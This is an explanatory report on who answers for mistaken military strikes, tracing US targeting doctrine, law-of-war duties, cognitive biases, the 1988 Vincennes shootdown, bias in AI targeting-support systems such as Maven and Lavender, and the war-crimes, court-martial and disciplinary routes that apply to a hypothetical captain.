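# Accountability for soldiers' combat decisions and for AI-assisted targeting

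## How combat decisions go wrong, and where AI enters them

A soldier is accountable for a decision to use force when someone can require the soldier to explain it and can impose criminal, disciplinary, professional or financial consequences if it was wrong. Armed forces maintain courts, investigations and retraining for this purpose because people in combat misjudge what they see, mistaking civilians for fighters or, in a case described below, an airliner for a warplane.

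The US military used artificial intelligence (AI) in its war against Iran to sift satellite and signals intelligence and flag possible targets, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, some members of Congress asked whether AI had contributed to the error. Deciding who should answer for such a strike requires knowing who does what in the steps leading up to it.

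### The steps of a deliberate strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine manual published by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice. A hypothetical target would be a warehouse that analysts suspect holds missiles.

Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, sets the objectives, ranks the kinds of target by importance and decides who may approve what. Intelligence analysts then enter the warehouse in a database under its own identifying number and open an electronic folder for it. The folder holds imagery, coordinates, an account of what the building does for the enemy and, later, the exact points to aim at. Everyone who works on the target later uses this folder, so an old photograph or a wrong description can reach the pilot.

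A commander who sees a high risk that the analysts have mischaracterised the building, or that civilians also use it, can ask the wider intelligence community to check. The manual calls this optional check vetting, and warns that vetting every target would leave the agencies too little time for the risky ones. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers.

Next, a validation board or similar body asks whether hitting the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire). A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises at this stage but does not decide, and should be available at every other stage too. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the list of valid targets, with any restrictions it needs. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

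The air, land or naval part of the force can now nominate the warehouse for attack in a given period. Specialists pick a weapon, and trained staff estimate the harm it would do to nearby people and buildings. In *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, Waldman and Paradis (2022) describe this estimate as something like a points system, in which more expected harm requires stricter precautions and approval from a more senior officer. If the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the president decides. Otherwise the joint force commander, or whoever holds the delegated authority, approves, rejects or amends the list of targets.

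Orders then go out to the unit. Its crews plan the mission, and before they release a weapon, someone has to confirm that the object in view is the one in the target folder. If it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, they must call off the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

A deliberate strike normally takes at least 24 hours to prepare and check, according to Waldman and Paradis. A "dynamic" strike, on a target that turns up unexpectedly, goes through a shortened form of the same checks, and a strike in self-defence can skip most of them. One Air Force officer told the *New York Times* that self-defence strikes made up about 80 per cent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. That figure is not a count, but if it is even roughly right, most strikes by then could skip most of the checks.

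### The three rules on attacks

The lawyer's questions come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, and three duties do most of the work.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school with troops inside can meet both conditions, but may no longer meet them once the troops leave.

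Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the number of civilians who actually die, whether many or none, does not by itself show whether the attack was lawful.

Precautions make it possible to meet the other two duties. The attacker has to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, give warning unless surprise is essential, and cancel the attack if the facts change.

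### Biases in human judgement

People can break all three rules without meaning to. Some errors come from bad information or bad luck. Others come from biases, which tend to push decisions in one direction, and four kinds of bias matter most for targeting.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. It causes harm mainly while analysts are building the target folder. An analyst who is sure that a house is a headquarters can read a line of cars outside as couriers arriving and an empty street as good security, and then no observation could convince the analyst that the house is not a headquarters.

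Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure or label and adjusting too little afterwards. If the first estimate is that nobody lives near the warehouse and video then shows families coming and going, the staff may raise the estimate to only two or three people. They would have said twenty if they had started from the video.

Scenario fulfilment is interpreting what is happening as the event one has trained for or been warned about. It occurs in the last minutes before a decision, when a crew must identify something quickly and already has an idea of what it will be.

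Group prejudice is judging people by the category they belong to instead of by what they do. The standard example is treating every adult man in a district as a fighter. This error is hard to detect because staff leave these men out of the estimate of civilian harm before a strike, and analysts leave them out of the count of civilian deaths afterward. The strike then looks both proportionate and accurate, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

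### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying some 290 people over the Persian Gulf. It is one of very few mistaken attacks with a second-by-second record of both what the machine displayed and what the people believed. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew, and investigators recovered its tapes. The following account comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

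Flight 655 left on a scheduled trip to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had heard warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend and knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. They also remembered the USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake the year before.

Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Throughout the flight it recorded a steady climb and a transponder code, 6760, in the mode that civil aircraft use. Military aircraft can use that mode too, so the code suggested a civil aircraft but didn't prove it. About three minutes into the flight, an operator reported a different code, in a military mode, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators found a probable explanation. The operator had selected the airliner on his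 screen as it took off, but the gate, the area from which his equipment read codes, stayed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft parked there could have sent the code he reported.

From then on the track carried the label F-14. The ship broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply; the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to that frequency during a busy climb. One officer stood and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another operator began calling out, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on as fact without checking the same readout on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. Rogers fired when the aircraft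 was about 10 miles away. The airliner was still climbing when the first missile struck it at 13,500 feet.

The crew's memories then changed to fit what they had believed. Several recalled an aircraft at about 7,800 feet and descending. When Fogarty's team compared one supervisor's recollection with the tapes, they found that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile had hit it.

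Navy medical specialists suggested scenario fulfilment as an explanation, and Fogarty accepted it for the operator who reported the descent. Anchoring on the first F-14 report and later confirmation bias also fit the record, though the investigation did not use those terms. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone. But he found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told, and recommended no discipline.

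Senior officers disagreed about whether to censure the air-warfare adviser, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named as Commander Lustig. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. He gave Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure his information was accurate. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one report had settled the matter, given how little time Rogers had. He saw no culpability, and added that a letter meant to be private was unlikely to stay private in such a public case. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn, so nobody was punished, even mildly. The United States apologised and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, told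 Iran that it would offer the victims' families compensation.

Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's accurate height, speed and code, and left the identification to them. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Some of the crew misread the numbers and others never looked at them, and the large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. People often cite the case as a lesson about trusting machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses it to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is correct. The paper says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The Navy's own record does not support this, because Aegis made no identification for the crew to reject.

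### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Aegis was that day assisting people who made the decisions themselves, and most military AI now has the same role. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. For example, it might alert an officer that a building is probably a missile store. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that someone launches into an area, where it picks out a vehicle and dives on it.

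The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists AI decision support and autonomous weapons separately but holds that the same law covers both. The difference matters for accountability because with decision support a person has always approved the particular target, while with an autonomous weapon the last human decision may come before anyone knows what the target will be. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most of the debate has been about the weapons. Most current use seems to be elsewhere, and the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) places it upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks.

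In the warehouse example, AI can find the building in satellite images, draft part of its folder, move it up the queue and help assess the damage. Automation was already part of this work in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it as "decision support technology" and warned staff against relying on it for targeting expertise. The pace has since increased. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets, lets an officer turn a detection into a proposed target inside one program. Lyngaas quotes a Pentagon official who said that people used to move such detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Kahn and colleagues report that one Army corps, with twenty people using Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command during the 2025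 bombing of Iran, has said that the system built there could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. At that rate, one officer reviewing every target alone, without sleep, would have less than a minute and a half for each. The work is presumably shared, but the calculation gives some idea of how brief human review may have to be.

### How a system comes to recommend a target

A system might be built to pick out insurgents from phone records, movements and video. Its builders first gather examples of people whom somebody has already judged to be fighters or civilians, and label them accordingly. Training then adjusts the software until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The trained system gives each new person a score, and everybody above some threshold appears on an analyst's screen.

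People decide how confident an AI targeting system must be before they act on its output. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and say the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

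Bias can enter at each of these stages. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, group its sources into three categories: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Training data may lack the case that matters. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* asks how many children holding sticks, if any, were among the examples from which a system learned to spot adults with guns.

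Labels are harder to correct because each one is only someone's earlier judgement. If the analysts who labelled the training examples had marked every adult man near a known hideout as a fighter, training would build their prejudice into the software. The usual test compares the system's output with more labels from the same analysts, so it would count outputs that repeated the prejudice as correct.

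Combat decisions can also go wrong because of assumptions about what behaviour means. Just Security relays reports that frequently changing phone numbers has been one of the signs used to mark people in Gaza as combatants. Civilians there also change numbers, because they lose their phones or their service in the war. People digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb, or they may be a road crew avoiding the heat. The Just Security article also gives a hypothetical rule that flags anything approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. That rule would have flagged Flight 655, which was flying towards the Vincennes at about 380 knots.

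Even a system with no such flaws can mislead when the people it looks for are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 fighters live among 99,000 civilians, and the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It will list 900 fighters and 4,950 civilians, so about 85 per cent of the people on the list are civilians. An officer told only that the system "catches 90 per cent" of fighters would not know that most of the people it lists are civilians.

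It is less clear than campaigners suggest that software makes human prejudice worse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI can amplify discrimination in ways that are hard to detect, and Acheson's *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) states without qualification that it does. There is good reason to worry, because a bad assumption in a shared system affects every analyst's cases instead of just one analyst's. But an army can test and correct one system more easily than the private prejudices of several hundred analysts. This helps only if someone tests the system against facts other than the labels that caused the bias.

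Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias may affect compliance with all three legal duties, especially precautions. Verification could suffer, for example, if the system that proposed the warehouse also selects the images the officer uses to check it, because the check would no longer be independent. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, would make this worse, and researchers have begun to measure it in future officers. Proportionality requires a judgement that counting alone cannot provide. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on models risks pushing that judgement aside and making civilian harm seem normal.

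### Four views on who should answer

Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon holds the human operator and the chain of command responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. Critics, including Just Security's contributor, argue that when AI is used, there can be nobody a court could fairly blame for some wrongful deaths. Others doubt that this is new, because human soldiers already escape blame for honest mistakes. Still others would hold armed forces and states, rather than individuals, accountable for repeated errors.

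## How a soldier is held to account for a mistaken or biased decision

A soldier who attacks the wrong target may face prosecution for a war crime, trial by court-martial (a military criminal court), punishment by a commander without a trial, a reprimand or removal from command, or retraining. None of these routes has a special rule about bias. The outcome depends on what the soldier believed and, on the lesser charges, how carefully the soldier formed that belief. A soldier who makes a sincere mistake because of bias can therefore escape the most serious charges but still face lesser ones.

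### One strike in three versions

In an invented case, a US Army captain defending a base on the edge of a town has received an intelligence warning about a white saloon car full of explosives. A drone crew sees people loading heavy containers into a white saloon, which then drives towards the gate. The captain approves a strike. The containers held water, and the strike kills a couple and their three children.

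In the careful version, the captain had the crew follow the car for most of an hour, asked a second analyst to look for civilians, and ordered guards to fire warning flares, which the driver ignored. The children had got into the car under a roof, out of the camera's view.

In the careless version, standing orders required the captain to have a second analyst check the video for civilians. The captain was sure this was the car from the warning and skipped the check. The video showed a child climbing into the back seat.

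In the reckless version, the analyst did check, and told the captain there seemed to be a child in the car and it might just be a family. The captain replied that everyone in that part of town worked for the enemy anyway, and ordered the strike without another look.

### The reasonable commander

The standard for judging the captain goes back to the trial of a German general, Lothar Rendulic. In 1944 he was retreating through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and wrongly thought that Russian troops were pursuing him. He had his men level villages, blow up roads and destroy ports. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in the Hostages trial, and in 1948 it acquitted him of the destruction in Finnmark but convicted him of other crimes. The judges asked whether the destruction could have seemed necessary to Rendulic, given "the conditions as they appeared to the defendant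 at the time", rather than whether it had been necessary.

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. It has developed into the reasonable commander standard, which tests whether a decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. Rendulic's case was about burnt property, but lawyers now apply the test to killing as well. Under this standard, a court can't use the later discovery that the car held water as evidence against the captain.

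The tribunal held that this protection applies only if the commander reached the faulty conclusion "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". The careless captain never considered that this might be a family car, and confirmation bias tends to make people overlook such possibilities. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later included a similar condition in its test for proportionality, which is based on a well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who had the right information but ignored it would not meet that condition.

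In *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (2018), Meier and Hill, US Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, describe how the Army applies the rule. The Army's 2017 guidance pairs every targeting duty with a duty to gather relevant information. For instance, the duty to attack only lawful targets comes with a duty to take reasonable steps to identify them. These duties bind only people with the authority to make the judgement in question, so a camera operator who knows nothing of an attack's military value does not have to weigh its proportionality.

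Under this guidance, an unintentional error breaks the law of war only if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion and the person was also culpably negligent, meaning careless well beyond ordinary negligence. Meier and Hill expect prosecutions to be extremely rare. The reasoning draws partly on US Supreme Court cases about when citizens may sue officials for damages, in which the judges wanted to give officials room for error. The same leeway may not be appropriate when an error kills civilians.

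Ignorance is not always a defence. In the Hostages trial, the judges held that a general who fails to read the reports sent to his headquarters cannot plead that he did not know what was in them. Meier and Hill extend the point to someone who has a duty to check a no-strike list, fails to do so, and hits a hospital that is on it. That person may lose the defence of ignorance if the failure was culpably negligent. The careless captain, whose orders required a second look at the video, is in a similar position.

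### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

An honest mistake is a false belief that the person sincerely holds. It is also reasonable if a careful person in the same position could have made it. The careful captain's mistake was honest and reasonable, while the careless captain's was honest but not reasonable. The reckless captain heard that the car might hold a family and decided that it did not matter, and so can hardly claim to have made a mistake.

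In American military courts, whether a mistake must be reasonable as well as honest depends on the charge. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Core Criminal Law Subjects*, the mistake need only be honest if the offence requires a specific intent or knowledge of a particular fact, but it must also be reasonable if the offence requires only a general intent. In a 2001 theft case, the judge had told the panel that the accused's belief that he could take the property had to be both honest and reasonable. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong and had harmed his defence, because theft requires an intent to steal, and someone who believes he has permission lacks that intent even if his belief is unreasonable.

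Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar, has applied the same distinction to the law of armed conflict. In his view, an honest mistake does not break that law if it is reasonable, but breaks the duty to take precautions if it is unreasonable. He uses two NATO attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999 as examples. In one, a pilot released a bomb at a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross. In the other, a crew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they took for a military supply office because their map was out of date. Milanovic considers the embassy mistake honest but probably unreasonable, because plenty of feasible checks could have prevented it.

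Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, point out that Milanovic's test is close to negligence, and that he may not have meant it for criminal trials. This matters because an attack can break the law of armed conflict, and the state may have to answer for it, even if no one committed a crime.

### War crimes prosecution

A state's own prosecutors or the prosecutor of an international court with jurisdiction can bring a war crimes case. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to try them or hand them over to another state for trial. The International Criminal Court (ICC) acts only when states fail to. The United States has not joined the ICC and normally charges its own soldiers with ordinary military offences such as murder.

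The prosecutor must prove a serious breach of the law of armed conflict, a link between the act and the conflict, and the state of mind that the crime requires (mens rea). American lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind. A captain who wants to kill the family acts with purpose, and one who is practically certain that the car holds a family acts with knowledge. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, even without being aware of the risk. Continental European lawyers have a rough equivalent of recklessness, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

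The ICC sets a high standard for criminal responsibility. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Being aware that it might occur is not enough. The drafters considered including recklessness and left it out. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, a pre-trial chamber interpreted Article 30 as including it, but later ICC judges rejected that interpretation.

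Under article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Article 30 requires so much for that element that almost any sincere mistake about the target negates it. For example, someone who attacks a car because they truly believe it contains a bomb does not intend to attack civilians. Hathaway and Khan read the statute as excluding responsibility even when the belief is unreasonable.

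Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, it is a grave breach to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack and thereby kill or seriously injure them. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty takes "wilfully" to cover intent and recklessness, including the attitude of someone who is not certain of a particular result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It does not cover ordinary negligence. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it may be bound by parts that have become customary law.

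The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the commentary's reading. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the trial judges wrote that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts 'wilfully'", and later judgments repeated this. In another case, the tribunal's appeals judges held that people who give an order are liable if they are aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out will involve a crime. The Special Court for Sierra Leone also accepted awareness of a substantial likelihood in its case against Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia.

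Hathaway and Khan conclude from their survey of the cases that, outside the ICC, recklessness is enough for a war crime. They do not think the Rome Statute contradicts this. The ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest cases, so a higher threshold makes sense there, and article 10 of the statute preserves other rules of international law.

Other scholars disagree. In 2014 separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, apparently taking it for a Ukrainian military transport. Kevin Jon Heller argued that if they honestly believed this, the attack was murder under domestic law but not a war crime under either the Rome Statute or the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law. Jens Ohlin has a more general objection. The rule of proportionality lets commanders attack a military target knowing that some civilians nearby will die. If knowingly endangering civilians counts as intentionally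 attacking them, Ohlin argues, all of these lawful attacks become crimes. He would prefer a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

Hathaway and Khan reply that incidental harm is a separate issue, and they seem right. A commander who bombs a known arms depot has aimed at a military target, and proportionality covers the harm to the houses next door. But the reckless captain has not established that the target is military.

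Ohlin's proposal is still attractive, because the authority for the recklessness standard is weaker than the number of judgments suggests. The leading cases dealt with matters such as the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo and killings in prison camps, and none dealt with a single strike on a misidentified target. The tribunal also rejected recklessness for murder under Common Article 3, the provision of the Geneva Conventions on civil wars. In the 1999 railway bridge attack, the pilot fired a second bomb after the first had hit a train, and the second hit the train too. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor could not agree on whether this was reckless, but agreed that there should be no investigation.

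Meier and Hill take a narrower view than the ICRC and appear to count harm to people as wilful only if it is intentional. Yet they accept that culpably negligent destruction of protected property can be a grave breach if it is wanton and extensive. Oddly, this means a commander could commit a grave breach by destroying a street through gross carelessness, but not by killing its inhabitants through the same carelessness.

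Neither the careful captain nor the careless one has committed a war crime under any of these readings of the law on attacks against civilians. A court following the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach could convict the reckless captain. The ICC probably could not, unless the prosecutor proved that the captain was practically certain that the people in the car were civilians. The ICC can sentence a convicted person to up to 30 years in prison, or to life in the gravest cases.

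### Court-martial

Commanders in the US military used to decide whether almost any offence went to trial. Specialised military prosecutors called special trial counsel now make that decision for certain serious offences committed after 27 December 2023 (Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, *Manual for Courts-Martial United States*, 2023, preface). These offences include murder and manslaughter. Commanders still decide on lesser charges such as dereliction of duty. In Britain, the Director of Service Prosecutions, a lawyer outside the chain of command, decides on serious charges.

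The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US forces, has no offence that exactly matches an unlawful attack. A killing in the line of duty is justified under the code if it complied with the law of war. Without that justification, prosecutors can charge the killing as an ordinary homicide, which they must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

Margulies (2016), in *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack*, sorts the possible charges by the state of mind each requires. Murder requires intent or at least wanton disregard for human life. Involuntary manslaughter requires culpable negligence and carries up to ten years in prison. Negligent homicide, which carries up to three years, requires only simple negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Margulies disagrees with US Central Command's suggestion that war crimes require intent, which it made in defending its decision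 not to prosecute anyone for the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz.

How culpable negligence is defined matters most for a soldier who was sincerely mistaken. Margulies equates it with recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial risk and disregarding it. The Army has taught a broader meaning. One example in *Involuntary Manslaughter*, an Army course text, is a person who points a pistol at someone as a joke and pulls the trigger, believing it is unloaded but without taking reasonable care to check. This person can be guilty despite being unaware of the danger. The careless captain also felt sure and skipped the check. A defence lawyer would answer that the captain, unlike the joker, had a military reason to fire and little time.

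Dereliction of duty is easier to prove. *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a page by the law firm UCMJ Defense, reproduces the judge's instruction to the panel. For a negligent failure, the prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The prosecution can also allege that a death resulted. Simple negligence is enough. One accused argued before the United States Court of Military Appeals (1993) that such a low standard suited only uncomplicated duties and should not apply to tactical decisions, but military courts have kept negligence as a basis for conviction.

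A biased soldier might have one defence, ineptitude. In *United States v. Nelson*, the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals noted that people who fail in a duty through ineptitude, rather than through wilfulness, negligence or culpable inefficiency, are not derelict. An officer who tried hard to weigh the evidence fairly but could not do it under pressure might therefore escape conviction, while one who never tried would not.

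Causation is a further obstacle to a homicide conviction, because the prosecution has to show that the accused's own error played a substantial part in the deaths. Margulies argues that this becomes difficult or impossible when many people each make a small mistake and none of them knows enough to see the danger. If the analyst had misread the video, the radio had failed and the guards had forgotten the flares, the captain's omission would be only one error among several.

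The careful captain has no case to answer at a court-martial. The careless captain could face charges of dereliction and perhaps negligent homicide, and on the Army's broader view could also face a manslaughter charge. The reckless captain could face a manslaughter charge on either view, and a murder charge if prosecutors thought they could prove wanton disregard for life.

Fighters who lack a soldier's legal permission to kill in war are far more exposed to prosecution for a mistaken attack. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder, in their absence, for their parts in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The judges thought the missile crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but held that this mistake was no defence because the crew would still have intended to kill the people on board.

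### Punishment without trial, reprimand, removal and retraining

The milder routes usually begin with an inquiry. US policy requires units to report any credible allegation that someone has violated the law of war, whether or not the violation might be a war crime. According to Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the commander responsible for the area then makes a first inquiry and may appoint an uninvolved officer to establish the facts and recommend what to do. If credible allegations of a war crime emerge, the commander must pass the case to criminal investigators or prosecutors.

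For a minor offence, the commander can impose non-judicial punishment under Article 15 of the code. The commander must find that the soldier committed an offence, such as dereliction of duty, but there is no judge or jury, and the result is not a criminal conviction. A soldier can usually refuse and demand a court-martial instead, but risks a heavier sentence. Punishments under Article 15 include extra duties, restrictions on movement, loss of pay and reduction in rank.

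A summary court-martial falls between non-judicial punishment and a full trial. A single officer hears minor charges and can confine a soldier for up to a month, again without a criminal conviction. Only enlisted personnel can be tried this way, so it is not available for the captain.

A superior can reprimand an officer or remove them from command even if they committed no offence, either because an inquiry found poor judgement or because the superior has lost confidence in them. Dickinson lists other such measures, including a bad efficiency report, reassignment, a bar on re-enlisting, financial liability for negligence and discharge from the service. These measures can do more damage than they appear to, since an officer with a formal reprimand on file may never be promoted again. Margulies thinks such penalties may do more than criminal charges to bring about change, because commanders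 who value their careers take them seriously. This is plausible, but he offers no figures to support it.

A commander can order retraining without finding anyone at fault. An individual soldier may have to repeat a course, or a whole force may have to revise its training before the next deployment. Retraining is the mildest measure and the only one aimed directly at how the soldier interprets evidence. Unlike a fine, it could teach the careless captain to look for signs that a suspicion is wrong.

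Other countries have similar inquiries. In Australia, a commander usually starts with a quick assessment. This can lead to anything from an informal inquiry to a board that compels civilian witnesses to testify and generally sits in public. A Canadian board of inquiry has at least two officers and must hand the matter to criminal investigators if it finds evidence of a crime. British forces hold service inquiries to establish facts, and ministers can set up inquiries outside the military.

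The US system gives commanders wide discretion over all this, and Dickinson accepts that their independence is sometimes questionable. She cites Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, who wanted a court of inquiry for the Kunduz strike because much of the inquiry could have been public. Fidell also suggested moving the decision to prosecute outside the chain of command. Congress has since done this for homicides such as manslaughter, but not for the lesser measures.

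The careful captain would probably receive no penalty, though the inquiry might recommend a clearer warning signal for drivers. The careless captain could realistically receive non-judicial punishment, or a reprimand and the loss of the command. A commander could use the same measures against the reckless captain, but using only these would treat a possible homicide as a lapse in discipline.

### What difference a bias makes

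Bias does not matter in itself, because these offences do not depend on why a soldier believed something, but it does affect what a prosecutor can prove.

On a charge that requires intent or knowledge, a bias helps the defence because it explains how a competent officer could watch people loading water and think they were loading a bomb. That makes the officer's claim of an honest mistake more believable. Fogarty's findings on the Vincennes show how leniently investigators can treat such errors.

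A charge of negligence raises the harder question of whether the reasonable commander has biases too. If the reasonable commander is an ordinary officer, tired and frightened, an error that most officers would make is reasonable. But if the standard is an officer who does what training and orders require, that officer would check the video however certain the answer seemed. The Rendulic ruling offers some support for both standards, since the judges looked at conditions as they appeared to the accused but also expected him to consider other possibilities. Courts are likely to be lenient about a misjudgement made in seconds under fire, but an assumption that a headquarters had weeks to question deserves less sympathy.

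A specific warning can make a biased decision reckless. Most officers have heard that people see what they expect to see, but such general knowledge does not make anyone reckless. If the captain knew that the same drone crew had wrongly identified two family cars that week, however, approving a third strike on the crew's word alone would mean taking a known risk. An officer who learns little about past errors is therefore safer from a charge of recklessness. The rule on unread reports and the duty to take reasonable steps reduce that advantage, but only where the law punishes negligence.

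Group prejudice also raises the question of whether a soldier's mistake was about fact or law. The reckless captain said that everyone in that part of town worked for the enemy. If the captain sincerely believed that the people in the car were fighters on their way to attack the base, that would be a mistake of fact and might be a defence. But if the captain thought that merely living there, or doing some job for the enemy, made people lawful targets, the mistake would be about the law. Under article 32 of the Rome Statute, being wrong about whether something is a crime is generally no excuse.

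Prejudice can also increase a sentence. The ICC's rules list a discriminatory motive among the aggravating circumstances, and US courts-martial may hear evidence that the accused deliberately chose a victim because of race, religion or national origin. Both rules apply only after a conviction, and they concern conscious hostility, so they have little relevance to an analyst who sincerely mistakes every young man on a motorcycle for a scout.

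### Commanders who did not approve the strike

The captain's superior, a colonel, was asleep when the missile hit the car. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the colonel could still be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

The best-known and harshest precedent is the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere. A US military commission convicted him in 1945 of failing to control his troops. The prosecution had not shown that he ordered the killings, and he said he had not known of them because the American advance had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in 1946, holding that commanders must take the measures within their power to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody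 had accused Yamashita of knowing about the crimes. The United States hanged Yamashita the same month as the ruling. Lawyers still argue over whether the commission inferred that he knew or punished him simply for being in command.

Later rules explicitly mention knowledge. Meier and Hill quote a US Army manual that holds commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known from reports or other means, that their troops were committing or about to commit war crimes, and did not take necessary and reasonable steps to stop or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute similarly makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's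 failure to control the forces properly.

The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, so it is an exception to the ICC's usual requirement of intent and knowledge. The court can convict a general for carelessness about a crime that the soldier could only commit on purpose.

The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba made the standard easier for commanders to meet. Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002. ICC judges convicted him in 2016 over murders, rapes and pillage by his men. In 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to control and investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance. It added that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that courts should not use hindsight to list what else he might have done.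 The appeals chamber also threw out part of the conviction because it covered crimes outside the charges. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the rest.

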